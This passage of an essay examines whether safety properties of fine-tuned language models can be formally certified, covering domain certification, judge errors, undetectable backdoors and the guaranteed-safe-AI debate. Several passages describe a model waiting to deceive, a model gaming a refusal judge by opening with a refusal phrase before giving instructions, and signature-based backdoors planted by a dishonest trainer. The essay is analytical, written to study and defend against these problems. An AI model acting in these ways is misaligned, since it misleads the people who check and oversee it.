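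Weight changes within the ball from clipped gradient descent have much smaller effects. If the entries of $W_Q x_i$ and $W_K x_j$ are about 1 in size, a change of total length 0.01 cannot move the attention score by as much as 1 in this layer. The bounds would then have to remain useful through the remaining few dozen layers.

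## What property a certificate for a large model could state

Even if bounds stayed useful through every layer of a large language model, a developer would still have to write the property $P$ as a formula that a computer can evaluate. Existing certificates use simple formulas, such as a minimum accuracy on examples from one distribution, an unchanged label or the absence of a listed harmful string. In each case people supply the inputs and the right or wrong answers, so anyone can check whether a single model satisfies the property by running it.

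Other properties are much harder to write down. A developer might want to prove that no fine-tuning run within certain limits can produce a model that tries to deceive its users, but "tries to" refers to the model's goals, and researchers have no agreed formula for those.

### Why goals have no agreed formula

A model's goal could be defined as whichever goal its actions serve best, but every pattern of behaviour serves some goal perfectly. For example, any model perfectly serves the goal of doing exactly what it would have done anyway. A workable definition has to exclude contrived goals like this one, and it isn't obvious which goals count as contrived.

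Natural goals can also be impossible to tell apart on the available inputs. If an agent learns to solve mazes in which the exit is always green, "reach the exit" and "reach something green" predict the same moves in every training maze. They predict different moves only in a maze with a green object somewhere other than the exit. For a general-purpose assistant, nobody can list all the situations in which an honest model would act differently from one that is waiting for a good moment to deceive.

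The other option is to certify a property of the model's internal values. Researchers can train a probe, a simple classifier that detects a concept from these values. "The probe's deception score stays below 0.3 on these prompts" is a proper formula, and interval bounds could in principle apply to it. However, the evidence that the score tracks deception comes from experiments on particular checkpoints. Other models in a region of weights may represent deception in ways the probe doesn't detect. The certificate could then be correct for the whole region even though some models in it deceive.

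### "Refuses every request in this class"

A property about refusals avoids the word "goal". It would look like this:

$$\forall \theta \in T,\; \forall x \in C: \; J(x, f(x, \theta)) = 1,$$

where $C$ is a set of dangerous requests and the judge $J$ returns 1 if the reply is a refusal.

A benchmark supplies a finite list for $C$, but the list leaves out paraphrases and translations of its requests. $C$ could instead be defined as every string that some classifier flags as dangerous, but the certificate would then not cover the dangerous requests that the classifier misses. Whether a request is dangerous can also depend on who is asking, since a toxicologist and a poisoner can ask about a lethal dose in identical words.

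The judge $J$ is another source of error. In the PATCHER experiments, the measured benefit of the defence more than halved when other models did the judging. Errors matter even more in a certificate, because statement (c) covers fine-tuners who train a model to exploit them. If $J$ looks for the phrase "I can't help with that", a model could open with those words, then give the instructions, and still satisfy the property. A language model would be a better judge, but the proof would then have to bound two networks.

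Conversations make both problems worse. Each new prompt includes the model's earlier replies, so the relevant inputs depend on $\theta$. Transcripts recorded from the original checkpoint don't cover the conversations a fine-tuned model would have. The property could instead cover whole conversations with every possible user, but $J$ would then have to decide whether twenty individually harmless answers are harmful together. The chance of failure also grows with each reply. If each reply has a 0.1% chance of being harmful, independently of the others, the chance that 1,000 replies include at least one that is harmful is 63%.

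When a model can use other software, the harm may depend on machines that the formula doesn't cover. A commenter on the 2024 essay *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety* gives the example of a program whose ordinary requests trigger an unknown bug in a database server elsewhere on the internet. To rule this out, a proof would need a description of every system the program might reach.

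### Domain certification

One existing method, VALID, covers every possible prompt. In *Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs*, Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025) consider a company that wants its medical chatbot to stay on medical topics even when users try to trick it. VALID adds a second, much smaller language model, called the guide, which is trained only on text in the permitted domain.

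Let $p(y \mid x)$ be the probability that the main model gives reply $y$ to prompt $x$, and let $g(y)$ be the guide's probability of writing the same text without seeing the prompt. The system draws a reply from the main model and releases it only if

$$p(y \mid x) \;\le\; 2^{cN} g(y),$$

where $N$ is the number of tokens in the reply and $c$ is a threshold that the company chooses. After $R$ rejected draws, the system declines to answer.

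A reply that fails the test never reaches the user. A reply that passes has a probability of at most $2^{cN} g(y)$ on each draw, and there are at most $R$ draws. So for every prompt,

$$\Pr[\text{system outputs } y \mid x] \;\le\; R\, 2^{cN} g(y).$$

The prompt does not appear on the right-hand side, so no wording of it can raise the limit. Suppose $c = 3$, $R = 1$ and the medical guide gives the 20 tokens of a reply about tax fraud an average probability of 0.01 each. Then $g(y)$ is $10^{-40}$ and the limit is about $10^{-22}$. For a medical reply with an average of 0.2 per token, the limit is above 1 and therefore restricts nothing.

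The medical test used Llama-3-8B as the main model and a guide with 184 million weights. Emde and colleagues also built systems for Shakespeare's plays and computer science news. With $c$ set so that each system rejected 10% of acceptable texts, 95% of the off-topic texts had a limit below $10^{-10}$.

Tighter limits make the system reject more acceptable replies. To get the limit below $10^{-5}$ for every off-topic text in the medical test set, the system had to reject 15% of acceptable replies. The score on PubMedQA, a set of medical research questions, fell from 73.4% without the filter to 66.7% at that limit and 47.7% at $10^{-10}$.

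#### One text at a time

The guarantee limits the probability of each text separately, but harmful advice can take many forms. Emde and colleagues suggest a limit of about $10^{-9}$ for a service that handles ten requests per second and can tolerate one bad reply a year. If a million harmful texts each just meet that limit, the bound on their combined probability is 0.001 per request, which allows about 315,000 bad replies a year.

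They acknowledge that the sum over all forbidden texts is intractable, so they instead use the highest limit in a finite sample. For 20-token replies with $c = 3$ and $R = 1$, the combined probability of all forbidden texts is at most $2^{60}$ times the guide's chance of writing any forbidden text of that length. To keep the total below $10^{-5}$, the guide's chance would have to be below about $10^{-23}$, which no practical amount of sampling could confirm.

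The method also checks only whether an answer is on topic, not whether it is true or safe. The guide scores the answer without the question, so "Once a year" gets the same score whether the question is about filing tax returns, where it is a good answer, or about how often to shower, where it is a bad one. Emde and colleagues add that the guide may not separate similar sentences with opposite meanings, so dangerous medical advice could pass.

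#### If the main model's weights change

The proof makes no assumption about how the main model computes $p(y \mid x)$. If a host lets customers fine-tune the main model but keeps the guide, $c$, $R$ and the filter fixed, the same limit holds for any dataset and training method. This limit is therefore a version of statement (c) for a complete system built on a large language model, and its proof requires no bound on the weights. The filter must use the fine-tuned model's actual probabilities, which the host can compute.

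A hostile fine-tuner could still train the model to spread its probability over many harmful wordings, each unlikely enough to pass. In the tax-fraud example, this would take about a dozen equally likely options for every token. Coherent text would be hard to write that way, but the theorem does not rule this out. Fine-tuning might also make the system reject nearly everything. As with the projection onto a certified box, someone who has downloaded the main model can run it without the filter.

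#### The 2026 follow-up

A guide model trained from scratch needs a lot of text from the domain. *Improving LLM Domain Certification with Pretrained Guide Models* (Zhang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) instead fine-tunes Llama-3.2-1B on 20,000 medical answers and 20,000 answers on other subjects. One version, PRISM-GA, raises the guide's probability for the medical answers and lowers it for the others. Another, PRISM-BC, turns the guide into a classifier that scores how medical a text looks.

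They also repeated the PubMedQA test. A question counts only if the model answers it correctly and the filter accepts the correct long answer.

| Guide | Score at a limit of $10^{-5}$ | Score at $10^{-10}$ |
|---|---|---|
| VALID, as Emde and colleagues report | 66.7% | 47.7% |
| VALID, as Zhang and colleagues report | 31.8% | 0.4% |
| PRISM-GA | 65.5% | 45.1% |
| PRISM-BC | 72.4% | 72.4% |

Zhang and colleagues do not explain why VALID did so much worse in their tests than originally reported. The threshold depends on the hardest off-topic text in the sample, so a more varied sample may be the reason. PRISM-GA does no better than VALID on this test if VALID's original figures are used.

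PRISM-BC scores almost as well as the unfiltered model's 72.5%, even at the stricter limit, but its certificate guarantees less. The proof still works if a fixed score replaces $g(y)$, so the limit on each text is valid. However, a classifier's scores, unlike a guide's probabilities, don't have to add up to 1 over all texts. A developer could divide the score of every flagged text by a trillion, which would make the limit on each one a trillion times tighter without making the classifier any better at recognising them. There would still be no useful limit on the total probability of forbidden text.

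Zhang and colleagues also tested the guides on medical misinformation, which they made by reversing correct answers and having a model write convincing explanations for the reversed answers. PRISM-BC scored 0.92 at separating false answers from true ones, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. VALID's guide scored 0.80, lower than Llama-3.2-1B without fine-tuning, which scored 0.84.

### Backdoors that inspection cannot find

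Statement (a) requires the starting checkpoint to have the property, which may be impossible to prove if someone else trained the checkpoint. Wurm's results show that finding a backdoor trigger is hard in the worst case, but realistic backdoors could still be easy to find. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) shows how to build some that are hard to find.

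The first construction uses a digital signature, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. A dishonest trainer adds a small circuit to an ordinary classifier. The circuit checks whether one part of the input is a valid signature for another part. If it is, the network gives the attacker's answer, and otherwise it behaves normally. A tester who can only run the network will not find an input that sets off the backdoor, because doing so would require forging a signature. Someone who reads the weights might notice the circuit.

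The second construction hides the backdoor even from people who read the weights. It applies to simple networks with a random first layer, where training adjusts only the layer on top. The dishonest trainer draws the random weights from a distribution with a secret direction, and can later flip the network's answer to an input by shifting it slightly along that direction. If a certain lattice problem from cryptography is hard, no efficient test can distinguish these weights from honest random ones, even with access to the training data.

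Suppose a fast, sound verifier checks that no slight change to an input can flip a network's answer. It can never certify a backdoored network, because some slight change does flip that network's answer. If it certified even 1% of honestly trained networks, running it would be a way to tell them apart from backdoored ones, which the theorem rules out. So it must return "unknown" for practically every honestly trained network too.

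The theorem concerns that simple type of network, and nobody has proved the same for a transformer. It also does not apply to certificates for a fixed list of inputs. A backdoored model can have 90% accuracy on 1,000 given questions, and a proof of that would be correct. For claims about all inputs, a buyer could ask for proof of how the developer trained the model. The proofs of declared training that Akgül and colleagues describe would help if the random numbers came from a source the developer could not influence.

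A buyer can't rely on fine-tuning to remove a backdoor either. Goldwasser and colleagues show how to rewrite any network so that gradient descent leaves its function unchanged. Statement (c) then holds under plain gradient descent for any property the network already has, but only because the network can no longer learn.

### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, argue that developers should aim for quantitative guarantees about an AI system's effects on the world. In their approach, a world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee might be an upper limit on the probability of some kind of harm.

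Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety*, doubts that anyone can build the first two parts for the threats that matter. A proof about a physical system is only as good as its description of the system. Engineers proved that the software on the Perseverance Mars lander was free of certain internal faults, but not that the lander would land. Dickson cites an analysis in which software accounts for about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions, so even perfect code would leave most of that risk.

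Biology is far harder to model. One proposal is to prove that a DNA synthesis machine will not make anything harmful. Dickson argues that predicting the effects of a new virus would require simulating a human body, which has about 36 trillion cells, for years. In 2022, the leading simulation of this kind covered one very simple cell for 20 minutes. Dickson adds that a customer who receives a proof about a chatbot cannot know whether it describes the system they are actually using.

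Supporters reply that this asks for more than they proposed. One reader objected in a comment on the essay that the aim was a machine that provably cannot make certain known pathogens, which doesn't require simulating bodies. Steve Omohundro, who co-wrote one of the papers Dickson criticises, answered in the discussion of *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety* that engineers can design systems so that proofs about them are feasible, instead of trying to verify existing ones. An untrusted AI could supply a design with a proof, which a simple trusted program would check before anyone used the design. Omohundro's main concern is infrastructure, such as hardware that cannot leak cryptographic keys.

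Critics can accept all of this and still object that it omits the main danger. A list of known pathogens does not cover new ones, and an AI system might do harm outside the protected infrastructure, a problem Omohundro calls "potentially huge". *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, supports AI tools that write verified software but argues that they cannot replace work on AI safety.

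Some of Dickson's objections are weaker for certificates about fine-tuning. A network's output is an exact function of its weights and input, so certifying a property of that output requires no model of physics or biology. The cryptographic proofs described earlier could also tie a certificate to particular weights, and eventually to the service that runs them. Specifying the property is still difficult, because a formula about outputs has to stand in for harm in the world. The critics have the stronger argument about broad properties such as "does not mislead", and the supporters about narrow ones such as "never issues this command without a valid password". An ordinary program placed between the model and the command can enforce the password requirement, whatever the model's weights are.

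### Proofs written by AI

Formal proofs used to take so much expert labour that few projects attempted them. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) expected AI to change this, because even if the AI sometimes writes nonsense, a small, reliable program can check each proof and reject the bad ones.

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how its model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries in a project with the company Theorem. The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests software on huge numbers of generated inputs (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026). Claude proved that the tested programs do not crash on any input of up to 64 megabytes, according to the Russian-language news site OpenNET (*Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при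 помощи AI*, 2026). Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that the earlier testing had missed.

Most of the specifications already existed. An automatic step turned each library's existing tests into formal statements, and everyone agrees that a program shouldn't crash. Where no specification exists, writing one is now the slow part. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, write that the bottleneck has moved to specifications, models and assumptions. Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* describes the same experience with a cryptography proof. People had to read every definition to make sure that it meant what the original paper meant, because a proof checker would accept a valid proof of the wrong statement. They spent most of their time making Claude's definitions readable.

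Claude could presumably verify the program that runs a language model, but this would show only that the program multiplies its matrices correctly. The model's behavior also depends on its weights, which nobody wrote to a specification. *Provably Safe AI*, another FAR.AI talk, suggests translating a network into ordinary code and verifying that code. In its example, an automated tool extracted a Python program from a network that had learned to add, and a verifier proved that the program adds any two numbers correctly. Unlike addition, refusing dangerous requests has no known exact definition or short algorithm.

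More proof-writing by AI also cannot overcome the complexity results. Unless NP equals co-NP, which few researchers expect, some true properties of ReLU networks have no short proof. AI may well discover tighter bounds for the networks people train, or design networks that are easier to verify. But it cannot prove statement (c) for refusal under ordinary fine-tuning limits, because the statement is false in that case.
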